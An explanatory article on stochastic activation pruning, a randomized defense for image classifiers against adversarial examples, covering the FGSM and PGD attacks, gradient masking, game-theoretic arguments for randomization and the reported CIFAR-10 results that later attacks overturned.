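# Stochastic activation pruning as a defense against adversarial examples, and how it was broken

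## What attack was the defense meant to stop, and how is robustness measured?

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets them wrong. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. SAP is applied to an image classifier that has already been trained. Each time the classifier processes an image, SAP sets a random selection of its internal values to zero, sparing large values more often than small ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reported an attack that reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. However, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that this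 attack had been run against a weakened version of SAP and that it failed against the real one. They then used a different attack to reduce the accuracy of a classifier defended by the real version to 0.1%.

### The classifier and its gradient

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs sorted into ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three color values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. (Researchers in this field often write "pixel" for a single one of those numbers, and the limits they put on an attacker apply to each number separately.)

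The classifier passes this list through a chain of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applying a simple nonlinear function. The SAP experiments use the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer i computes hⁱ = φ(Wⁱhⁱ⁻¹), where Wⁱ holds the layer's weights, φ is the ReLU and h⁰ is the image x. The last layer instead produces ten probabilities, one per class, and the classifier outputs the most probable class.

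The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a classifier with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The papers on SAP use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which requires calculating how the loss responds to each weight. A backward pass does this by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back toward the input.

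An attacker can also use backpropagation with the weights held fixed, continuing the backward pass to the image to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. Units that the ReLU has set to zero contribute nothing to the gradient, because a small change in their inputs leaves their output at zero.

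### Small changes that flip the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tested, they computed a barely visible change that made the network mislabel the image. Random noise was much less effective. When they added enough noise to make handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but it misclassified all the adversarial versions made for it, which had less than a tenth of that distortion.

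In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for adversarial examples that needs only a single weighted sum. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.031, the shift is about 0.95. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by only about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. The attack they based on this argument, which needs little computation, fooled a range of deep networks.

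"Barely visible" is too vague to test, so researchers replace it with a bound on every pixel. An adversarial example x′ for an image x must be misclassified and must satisfy

$$\max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the ℓ∞ distance between the two images. Under this rule, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by at most ε. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the rule matches real threats imperfectly, but they think a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. ε has to stay well below half the brightness range, because an attacker who could change every pixel by half the range could turn any photograph into a plain gray square.

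The papers state the bound on two scales. Dhillon and colleagues measure it in brightness levels from 0 to 255 and call it λ, while the attack papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1 and call the bound ε. Dividing λ by 256 gives ε, so λ = 4 is ε = 0.0156, which Athalye and colleagues write as 0.015, and λ = 8 is ε = 0.031. The larger bound matters most for SAP because the 0% accuracy reported in 2018 and the 0.1% reported in 2020 were both measured at ε = 0.031.

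### One step or many

The attacker wants the change r, within the bound, that makes J(θ, x + r, y) as large as possible. For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly. But close to x the loss is roughly J(θ, x, y) plus the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry, and that expression is easy to maximize: move every pixel by the full ε, upward where its gradient entry is positive and downward where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

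$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Suppose three pixels have values 0.500, 0.200 and 0.990, with gradient entries 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3, and ε = 0.031. FGSM moves them to 0.531, 0.169 and 1.021, and the attacker then cuts the last back to 1.000, the maximum pixel value. The expected rise in loss is 0.031 × 0.8 + 0.031 × 0.1 + 0.010 × 0.3, or about 0.031. An image has a thousand times as many pixels, so the total rise can be much larger. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the second pixel moves as far as the first although its entry is an eighth of the size. An error that flips a sign therefore moves that pixel the full distance in the wrong direction.

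The straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new position:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here Π is the projection that moves any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. With α = 0.008, the first pixel in the example would go from 0.500 to 0.508, then up or down again depending on the new gradient. If it rose four times in a row, it would reach 0.532, and the projection would return it to 0.531.

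In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test. They started it from random points within the allowed range, as many as 100,000 for a single image, and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from deterministic networks, where the backward pass returns the gradient of the same function that classifies the image, so it doesn't cover networks that change at random between passes.

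Extra steps can strengthen an attack even on an undefended network. Dhillon and colleagues set out to protect a 20-layer classifier that labeled 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. One FGSM step at λ = 2 lowered its accuracy to 56.4%, and two steps of one brightness level each lowered it to 50.1%. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, noting that its inventors never meant it to be a strong one.

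### What the attacker may know

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The per-pixel bound defines the capabilities. The work on SAP assumes a white-box attacker, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as one with full knowledge of the system. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST explains that this assumption tests a system against the worst case. White-box tests include adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the particular defense.

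Randomness complicates the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the defense. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the network's architecture, its weights and the defense procedure, including the probabilities behind every random choice, but not the outcomes of those choices when the classifier labels the finished image. With SAP, the attacker knows how likely each activation is to survive but not which ones will. Carlini and colleagues consider it fair to keep these outcomes secret, much like a cryptographic key, because the defender draws new randomness for every input, so learning an old draw doesn't help the attacker. They contrast this with adding a fixed random vector to every output, which an attacker could find by subtraction.

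Keeping the random draws secret also gives only limited protection, because an attacker who knows the probabilities can run their own copy of the defended network and generate as many draws as their computing power allows. Making this slow does not help the defender. Athalye and colleagues point out that taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

### Counting the failures

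Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation bound. A randomized classifier can label the same image differently on different passes, so measuring its accuracy also requires a rule for choosing one label. Dhillon and colleagues average the outputs of multiple passes and take the label from the average.

Robust accuracy is measured as the fraction of images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may make the model misclassify more images. A defense can therefore withstand one attack without being robust, and a single successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

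Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Dhillon and Carlini report some of their results as targeted success rates and their main result as accuracy, and neither figure determines the other. If a targeted attack succeeds on half the images, accuracy may be well below 50%, because the classifier may give some of the remaining images a wrong label other than the target.

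The SAP paper compares the method with two older techniques, dropout and adversarial training. Dropout sets activations to zero at random, normally during training, with the same probability for each. SAP is more likely to keep large activations, and the paper argues that this lets it run on an already trained network without much loss of accuracy. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues treat it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the input change that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep that loss low.

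Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gives an idea of what real robustness looked like in 2017. It correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM at λ = 8, and 45.8% of images attacked with twenty steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

### Attacks from a second network, and gradients that mislead

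An attacker can make adversarial examples without computing gradients on the target network, because examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different images, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes examples on one network and uses them against another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on a commercial service that they could only query. They trained a substitute network on the service's answers and made adversarial examples for it, and the service mislabeled 84% of them. When a defense is added to an existing classifier, Carlini and colleagues recommend using the undefended classifier as the source of the examples. SAP is such a defense, and its undefended classifier is the unpruned network, which has the same weights.

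Transfer attacks should be weaker than white-box attacks, since a white-box attacker knows everything a transfer attacker knows and more. The results for Mądry and colleagues' network fit this pattern. Its accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy without adversarial training. If transferred examples lower accuracy more than direct ones, the direct attack has probably gone wrong.

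The usual cause is gradient masking, a term Papernot and colleagues introduced for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient. Papernot and colleagues produced the effect by adversarially training a classifier on FGSM examples that were too weak, with ε = 0.15, and then attacked it at 0.3. Direct FGSM succeeded on 10% of images, while examples made on a substitute model succeeded on 39%. After training at the full 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%, so the stronger training protected against both attacks.

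## How does stochastic activation pruning work, and why was it expected to help?

Unlike adversarial training, which changes a network's weights, SAP changes only the activations that each layer of a trained network passes to the next.

### Pruning one layer

Take a layer with m units and let hⱼ be the activation of unit j. SAP first converts the activations into probabilities by dividing the size of each one by the total:

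$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |h_k|}.$$

It then picks a unit at random with these probabilities, and does so r times in all. Picked units stay in the pool, so the same unit can come up more than once (statisticians call this sampling with replacement). Units that come up at least once survive, and SAP sets the others to zero. A single sample misses unit j with probability 1 − pⱼ, and all r samples miss it with probability (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, so its chance of surviving is

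$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r.$$

Finally, SAP scales up each surviving activation by dividing it by its qⱼ. The next layer receives hⱼ/qⱼ from each unit that survived and zero from the rest. Dhillon and colleagues apply the procedure after every ReLU in the network, so the next layer's activations are pruned in the same way.

Suppose a layer has four units with activations 4, 2, 1 and 1, and r = 4. The activations add up to 8, which gives the following values.

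| Activation | Chance per sample (p) | Chance of surviving (q) | Value if it survives | Mean value after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 4.27 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.93 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 2.42 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 2.42 | 1 |

If the four samples are units 1, 1, 2 and 1, the layer passes on 4.27, 2.93, 0 and 0. If they are units 1, 3, 4 and 1, it passes on 4.27, 0, 2.42 and 2.42. On average, the layer keeps about 2.4 of the four units.

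Large activations survive more often than small ones, but not in proportion to their size. The first activation in the table is four times as large as the last, but it survives only about 2.3 times as often. On each draw, the original algorithm samples a unit with probability proportional to its absolute value, and SAP keeps the units it samples. Athalye and colleagues mistakenly write that SAP drops neurons with a probability proportional to their absolute value.

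### Averaging many forward passes

The printed algorithm runs a single forward pass and returns its output. Dhillon and colleagues mention averaging outputs over several passes, each with a new pruning draw, in only one sentence about their experiments. In their later re-evaluation, Dhillon and Carlini used 100 passes per image.

This averaging step is central to the dispute over SAP. The copy of SAP that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 did not average its outputs, and it needed twice the prescribed r to reach the same accuracy on unaltered images.

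Averaging the predictions from many passes allows much heavier pruning at the same accuracy. Suppose that, in a problem with two classes, the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.9 in 70% of pruning draws and 0.2 in the other 30%. A single pass mislabels the image 30% of the time. Over 100 passes, the average probability is close to 0.69, so the averaged classifier almost always labels the image correctly. Averaging also removes most of the randomness from the final label, because two averages over 100 passes will rarely differ on it.

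### What the scaling preserves

Dividing by qⱼ leaves each unit's mean unchanged. The unit equals hⱼ/qⱼ with probability qⱼ and zero otherwise, so its mean is qⱼ · hⱼ/qⱼ = hⱼ. The next layer takes weighted sums of these values, so the means of those sums are unchanged too. Dhillon and colleagues point out that if the whole network were linear, SAP would on average behave exactly like the unpruned network.

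This no longer holds after the ReLU. Suppose a unit in the next layer gives the four activations in the table weights of 1, −2, 0 and 0. Without pruning, its sum is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, and the ReLU leaves it at 0. With pruning, the sum is negative whenever the second activation survives, and the ReLU turns it into 0. But in 31% of draws only the first of the two survives, which makes the sum 4.27. The mean of the sum is still 0, but the mean after the ReLU is 0.31 × 4.27, or about 1.33, because the ReLU removes the negative errors that would have cancelled the positive ones.

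More passes do not fix this, because the average settles at 1.33. An SAP classifier averaged over many passes is therefore close to a fixed function, but that function differs from the unpruned network by an amount that only experiments can show. Dhillon and colleagues found that the two perform similarly on unaltered images, with SAP-100 losing between six and seven percentage points of accuracy.

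### Choosing the sampling count

With r = 1, only one unit in the example layer survives, and its value becomes 8 whichever unit it is, so almost all the information about the image is lost. With r = 40, even the smallest activations survive 99.5% of the time and come out as 1.005 instead of 1, so the layer is practically unpruned. Dhillon and colleagues wanted a value in between, small enough to "deceive the adversary" but large enough to leave ordinary accuracy nearly intact. They state r as a percentage of the number of units in the layer, which can exceed 100 because the same unit can be drawn more than once.

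SAP-100, with r equal to the number of units, still prunes a good deal. In a wide layer, the chance of surviving is then roughly

$$q_j \approx 1 - e^{-|h_j| / \bar h},$$

where h̄ is the layer's mean absolute activation. A unit at the mean survives 63% of the time, a unit at twice the mean 86%, and a unit at a tenth of the mean about 10%. The scaling has an odd effect on that last unit. When it does survive, dividing by a chance of about 0.1 raises it to slightly above the mean. In fact no survivor under SAP-100 is ever smaller than the layer's mean, so weak activations are usually absent and occasionally as strong as an average one.

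### Dropout, and why SAP needs no retraining

Like SAP, dropout scales up the units that survive, but it gives every unit the same chance of surviving. To keep an average of 2.4 units in the example layer, dropout would need a survival chance of 0.61. It would then lose the largest activation in 39% of draws, compared with 6% for SAP. The variances of the four units add up to about 14 for dropout and about 6 for SAP. SAP adds more noise than dropout to the small activations and much less to the large ones.

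Dhillon and colleagues could add SAP to a trained network without retraining it because pruning usually keeps the strongest activations in each layer and leaves each unit's mean activation unchanged. Later layers therefore get inputs fairly close to those they received in training. A defender can also add SAP to an adversarially trained network. The drawback is that each image needs many forward passes at test time instead of one.

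### The argument from game theory

Why should random pruning make a classifier harder to fool? Dhillon and colleagues treat attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a policy π, a probability distribution over pruning draws. The attacker knows π and chooses a policy ρ, a probability distribution over changes within the perturbation bound. With s for a pruning draw, M_s(θ) for the network pruned by it and δ for the change to the image, the defender wants to solve

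$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi,\ \delta \sim \rho}\big[J(M_s(\theta),\, x + \delta,\, y)\big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's best reply to a given policy, and the outer minimum is the policy for which that reply does the least damage. In general, the best strategies in such games are mixed, meaning the players choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always plays rock loses to an opponent who knows it.

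Choosing at random between classifiers can make a defender harder to attack. Suppose the defender has two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker can make one of two changes to an image. Change 1 fools only A, and change 2 fools only B. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker makes the change that fools it and succeeds every time. If the defender tosses a fair coin for each image, either change succeeds half the time, so accuracy rises from 0% to 50%. A biased coin is worse. If the defender uses A 70% of the time, the attacker makes change 1 and accuracy is only 30%.

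By the same reasoning, an attacker who doesn't know which pruning draw SAP will use should raise the loss averaged over all draws. For a small change to the input, this means using FGSM with the average gradient. Dhillon and colleagues derived this attack themselves and noted that an attacker can't calculate the average exactly but can estimate it from a sample of draws.

### Where the argument falls short

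The formula supports randomness in general, not pruning by activation size in particular. Dhillon and colleagues chose one policy by intuition and tested it, without solving the outer minimization. Random noise on the weights or activations is also a mixed strategy, but they found that it gave no protection. The formula therefore cannot explain why SAP seemed to do better, and they left that question open.

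The coin toss also helps only because A and B have different weaknesses. If a third change fooled both, the attacker would use it every time, and accuracy would return to 0% however the defender mixed A and B. Dhillon and colleagues suspected a similar problem with dropout, which gave little protection in their tests. They thought training with dropout pushes all the randomly thinned networks toward similar behavior. SAP's pruned networks may also behave alike, since they share one set of weights.

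The scaling strengthens this worry. Suppose an attacker's change to the image raises one of the small activations in the example layer from 1 to 1.2. SAP will still prune that unit in more than half of the draws, but the unit's mean after scaling rises to 1.2, as it would without pruning. In a linear network, the averaged output on an adversarial example would therefore equal the unpruned network's incorrect output. With ReLUs, this holds only approximately. Preserving the mean lets SAP work without retraining, but it also tends to preserve the original network's weaknesses.

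Averaging raises another problem because the game assumes that the defender answers with one random draw. Suppose there are only two classes and, under change 1, classifier A gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 while B gives it 0.8. Picking one at random is right half the time, but the average is 0.45, which is wrong every time. If B had given 0.95, the average would have been 0.525, which is right every time. Averaging replaces a random outcome with a nearly fixed one, which can be better or worse. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proved that picking one classifier at random is never less robust than always using the least robust one, but averaging the classifiers' raw scores has no such guarantee.

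If the final label is almost deterministic, the randomness may help mainly by disturbing the attacker's search. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies defenses that clean up images with a generative model, counts robustness as genuine if it remains when the attack and the test use the same fixed random draw. It attributes the rest to the difficulty of finding an effective attack while the randomness changes, which is a form of gradient masking. The game-theoretic argument doesn't establish which of these SAP would provide.

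### When mixing classifiers helps

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made a more careful case for randomization in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They studied problems with two classes and an attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering images. They proved that no deterministic classifier and attack can each be the best reply to the other in this game, so training against one attack always leaves the classifier vulnerable to a different one. They also showed how to improve any deterministic classifier by choosing at random between it and a second classifier, which is the best one against the best attack on the original. If the original is chosen with high enough probability, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case risk than the original alone.

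In their toy example, an attacker can change a classifier's label for eight points near its boundary. Moving the boundary, as adversarial training would, prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. Mixing the old classifier evenly with a new one makes six of the old attacks succeed only half the time and creates three new attacks that also succeed half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is then 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5, which is lower than the seven left by moving the boundary.

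The theorem gives no minimum for the size of the gain, and it depends on a second classifier chosen to resist attacks on the first. SAP gets its classifiers by randomly pruning activations in a single network, without selecting them to resist attacks on one another, so the theorem provides little support for SAP.

The practical defense that Pinot and colleagues built from their theorem also failed in later tests. They mixed an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on adversarial examples for the first. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, they reported 55% robust accuracy for the mixture and 42% for adversarial training alone. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) rebuilt the defense with five network designs and found the mixture less robust than adversarial training alone in every case. With a 20-layer network, the mixture had 61.1%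 accuracy under the kind of attack that Pinot and colleagues had used but only 40.7% under a new attack, compared with 45.7% for the adversarially trained network alone.

The older attack followed the gradient of the loss averaged over both networks, which can produce a change that fools neither. For example, the boundaries of two linear classifiers might lie in perpendicular directions from an image, each at 0.9 of the distance the attacker may move. An attacker who moves straight toward one boundary can cross it and fool the mixture half the time. Moving diagonally between them covers only 0.71 of the allowed distance in each direction, so it crosses neither. The new attack targets the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's expected accuracy.

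Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly labeled about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, so the three seemed well suited to mixing. An even mixture of them was 43.4% accurate under the older attack and 14.9% accurate under the new one. An attacker who targets several networks together may find one change to the input that fools them all, even when attacks on one network rarely work on another.

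In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks, meaning the shares of images on which an attacker can make each one fail. Let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but never both with the same change. Mixing beats the better of the two classifiers if and only if

$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

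An even mixture is then best, with risk (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. If an attacker can fool each classifier on 60% of images and P is 20%, mixing lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the two risks are 40% and 80%, the same P is too small for mixing to help, and the defender should use the better classifier alone.

For any number of classifiers, with risks sorted from lowest to highest, the mixture's risk cannot fall below

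$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k}.$$

This bound alone is not evidence against SAP. An ordinary undefended network has a risk of nearly 100% at ε = 0.031, but even if every pruned network were that weak, the bound for M of them would be 1/M. SAP has an enormous number of possible pruning draws, so the bound would be close to zero. But the risk would only be that low if each change fooled only one pruned network. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that P is hard to make large in practice, because adversarial examples made for one classifier so often fool another. If an attacker could fool each of two pruned networks on every image, a P of 10% would still leave the mixture with a risk of 95%. The 2020 attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%, which suggests that the same changes fool many of the pruned networks, since for nearly every image a single change made the averaged output wrong.

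Mixing classifiers can bring modest gains when each one is already robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five 20-layer networks in sequence, each on adversarial examples for the mixture so far. The mixture kept 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of their own stronger attack, compared with 42.0% for one adversarially trained network. Mixing five networks, each trained with ordinary adversarial training and no attempt to make them differ, already gave 45.8%.

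### Does the classifier have to be random?

Later theory also casts doubt on whether a defender needs secret randomness. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) showed that in problems with two classes, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one at least as robust. This is compatible with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, who start from a deterministic classifier and find a mixture that improves on it, because the deterministic replacement can be more complicated than any classifier in the mixture. However, in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) concluded that randomization can be crucial in problems with more than two classes, such as CIFAR-10, which has ten.

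Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a construction that resembles SAP's averaging. They make many random draws once, reuse them for every image, and take a majority vote. With enough draws, this deterministic classifier fails almost only on images where an attacker could already make the randomized one wrong about half the time or more. Their proof requires tens of millions of draws for CIFAR-10 at λ = 8 if the margin around one half is ten percentage points, but in practice they needed far fewer. Using a different defense based on random filters, they trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters. The majority vote kept 63.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 passes with fresh random filters. If averaging over pruning draws made SAP robust, a large enough fixed set of draws should be about as robust.

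Some kinds of randomness do come with a guarantee. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, analyzed a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. They measured the distance α between two images as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. For two images at that distance, the probability of any given label can differ by at most

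$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When α equals σ, the limit is 0.38. It holds for every network and every attack within that distance, because the noisy versions of two nearby images overlap and no later computation can separate them again. That argument needs noise that stays the same whatever the attacker does to the image. In SAP, the attacker's change alters the activations and, through them, each unit's chance of surviving. Dhillon and colleagues proved no comparable limit for SAP, so the case for it rested on their experiments.

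## What did its authors test and find?

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on two tasks, labeling the photographs in CIFAR-10 and playing Atari video games. For the photographs they trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections that skip some layers. It labeled 89.8% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked the network with and without SAP at bounds λ from 1 to 64 brightness levels. At λ = 64 the changes are easy to see and all the networks did little better than guessing, so the researchers concentrated on smaller bounds.

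### One step with 100 pruning draws

Dhillon and colleagues mainly tested the defense against FGSM with the gradient averaged over pruning draws, an attack they had derived from their game. The attacker estimated the average from 100 backward passes through the pruned network, with a new draw for each pass. Later papers call this kind of averaging expectation over transformation (EOT).

Dhillon and colleagues first used the attack to choose how many samples to draw in each layer. Drawing about as many samples as the layer has units gave the best compromise between accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, so they used this setting, SAP-100, from then on. They tuned the defense against one particular attack, and a stronger attack might have favored a different setting or none.

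Dhillon and colleagues report that, under this attack, SAP-100 was more accurate than the unpruned network by 12.2 percentage points at λ = 1 (78.5% against 66.3%), 16.3 at λ = 2 (72.7% against 56.4%) and 12.8 at λ = 4. It was less accurate by 6.5 points on unaltered images and by 5.2 points at λ = 16. Because of the loss on unaltered images, SAP would by these figures reduce the total number of mistakes at λ = 1 only if more than about 35% of incoming images were adversarial, assuming all mistakes count equally.

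### Several small steps

The second attack was iterative. It is PGD without the random starting point, with steps of one brightness level and as many steps as λ allows, so an attack at λ = 4 takes four steps. Against SAP-100, the attacker averaged the gradient over 10 pruning draws at each step. (Athalye and colleagues wrote that SAP's authors had tested only a single step, but the published paper includes this attack as well.)

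Dhillon and colleagues also ran a transfer attack. They made adversarial examples on the unpruned network with the same iterative method, then measured SAP-100's accuracy on them.

| Network and attack | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network, attacked directly | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| SAP-100, attacked through itself | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| SAP-100, attacked with examples made on the unpruned network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

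SAP was a weaker defense than the first two rows of the table suggest. At λ = 4, the attack in those rows lowered accuracy by 58.8 points on the unpruned network and by only 6.6 points on SAP-100. The attacker in the third row lowered SAP-100's accuracy by 32.5 points, about five times as much, without drawing a pruning pattern or computing a gradient through SAP.

A transfer attack should not beat a direct one, and it probably did here because of gradient masking. An attacker who knows the defended network also has the unpruned one and could have run the third row's attack, so SAP-100's robust accuracy at λ = 4 is at most 50.8%. The 76.7% in the second row is its accuracy against an attack that a competent attacker would not have chosen.

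The third row does not justify crediting SAP with the full difference between 50.8% and 31.0%. In the first row, the attacker optimized the changes for the network that then classified them, and in the third row for a different network. Some adversarial examples fail to transfer between almost any two networks, so part of the gap would probably appear even if the second network were no more robust than the first. A fair comparison needs an attack that targets SAP and has useful gradients, which Dhillon and colleagues did not have.

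A paper they cite had already described the same pattern in a network with no randomness. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied a network that other researchers had adversarially trained with a one-step attack on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One-step examples made on the network itself gave it an error rate of 26.6%, while examples made on a different, undefended network gave it 36.3%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss curved sharply very close to each image, so the gradient at the image was a bad guide to the loss slightly farther away. The gradients were larger on average than in an ordinarily trained network (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they pointed in unhelpful directions.

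### Cost and noise

Dhillon and colleagues noticed that the transferred examples worked better. They attributed this to iterative attacks on SAP being "much more expensive to compute and noisier" than iterative attacks on the unpruned network.

The noise matters because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose a pixel's entry has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across pruning draws. An attacker who averages 10 draws gets the sign wrong about 38% of the time. This error rate falls to about 16% with 100 draws and below 0.1% with 1,000. At λ = 2, one step of two levels with 100 draws would move this pixel 1.4 levels in the useful direction on average, compared with 0.5 levels for two steps of one level with 10 draws each.

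The reported accuracies fit this account. At λ = 2, SAP-100's accuracy was 72.7% under the one-step attack with 100 draws and 80.2% under the two-step attack with 10 draws per step. The two-step attack was therefore weaker against SAP, although the comparison is uneven because it used fewer draws per step. On the unpruned network, which has no such noise, the second step made the attack stronger.

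The comparison is cleaner at λ = 1 because the iterative attack takes only one step, so only the source of the gradient differs. SAP-100's accuracy was 82.0% when the attacker averaged gradients over 10 draws of the pruned network, 78.5% with 100 draws, and 75.2% when the attacker used a single backward pass through the unpruned network.

Dhillon and colleagues also tried one-step attacks with up to 1,000 draws. More draws lowered SAP-100's accuracy further. They report that even with 1,000 draws it stayed above the unpruned network's accuracy at λ = 1 and λ = 2, but they don't claim this for other bounds.

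The reported computing time helps explain why the iterative attack used so few draws. One backward pass through SAP-100 for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so 100 draws took about 0.6 hours and 1,000 draws about 6 hours. At that speed, a four-step attack on the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10's test set takes more than four hours with 10 draws per step, almost two days with 100, and over two weeks with 1,000. This was an obstacle for researchers testing many settings, but it would be a much smaller one for an attacker altering a single image or for anyone with a faster implementation.

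The explanation also weakens the result. If the direct attack failed because it was noisy and needed a lot of computation, then the 76.7% figure reflects how much computation the attacker used and is weak evidence of how many images have an adversarial example within the bound.

### Other ways to add randomness

If SAP's benefit came from randomness as such, other random changes to the network, such as dropout, should help too. Dhillon and colleagues tested dropout in three ways. They added it to the trained network only at test time, trained new networks with it and kept it on at test time, and trained networks with it but switched it off at test time. When dropout was added only at test time, low rates made little difference at small λ, and accuracy then fell very quickly as λ grew. The networks trained with dropout did about as well as the unpruned network, whether or not dropout was on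 during the test.

They also added six other schemes to the same trained network:

| Scheme | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy weights | Adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 to each weight | More noise lowered accuracy under attack |
| Scaled weights | Multiplies each weight by a Gaussian factor with mean 1 | No added robustness |
| Fixed weight pruning | Keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero, with no randomness | Like the unpruned network when light, inaccurate when heavy |
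| Random weight pruning | Applies SAP's sampling rule to weights | Marginal gains at small λ in some settings |
| Noisy activations | Adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 to each activation | Accuracy fell quickly with the noise and with λ |
| Scaled activations | Multiplies each activation by a Gaussian factor with mean 1 | No added robustness |

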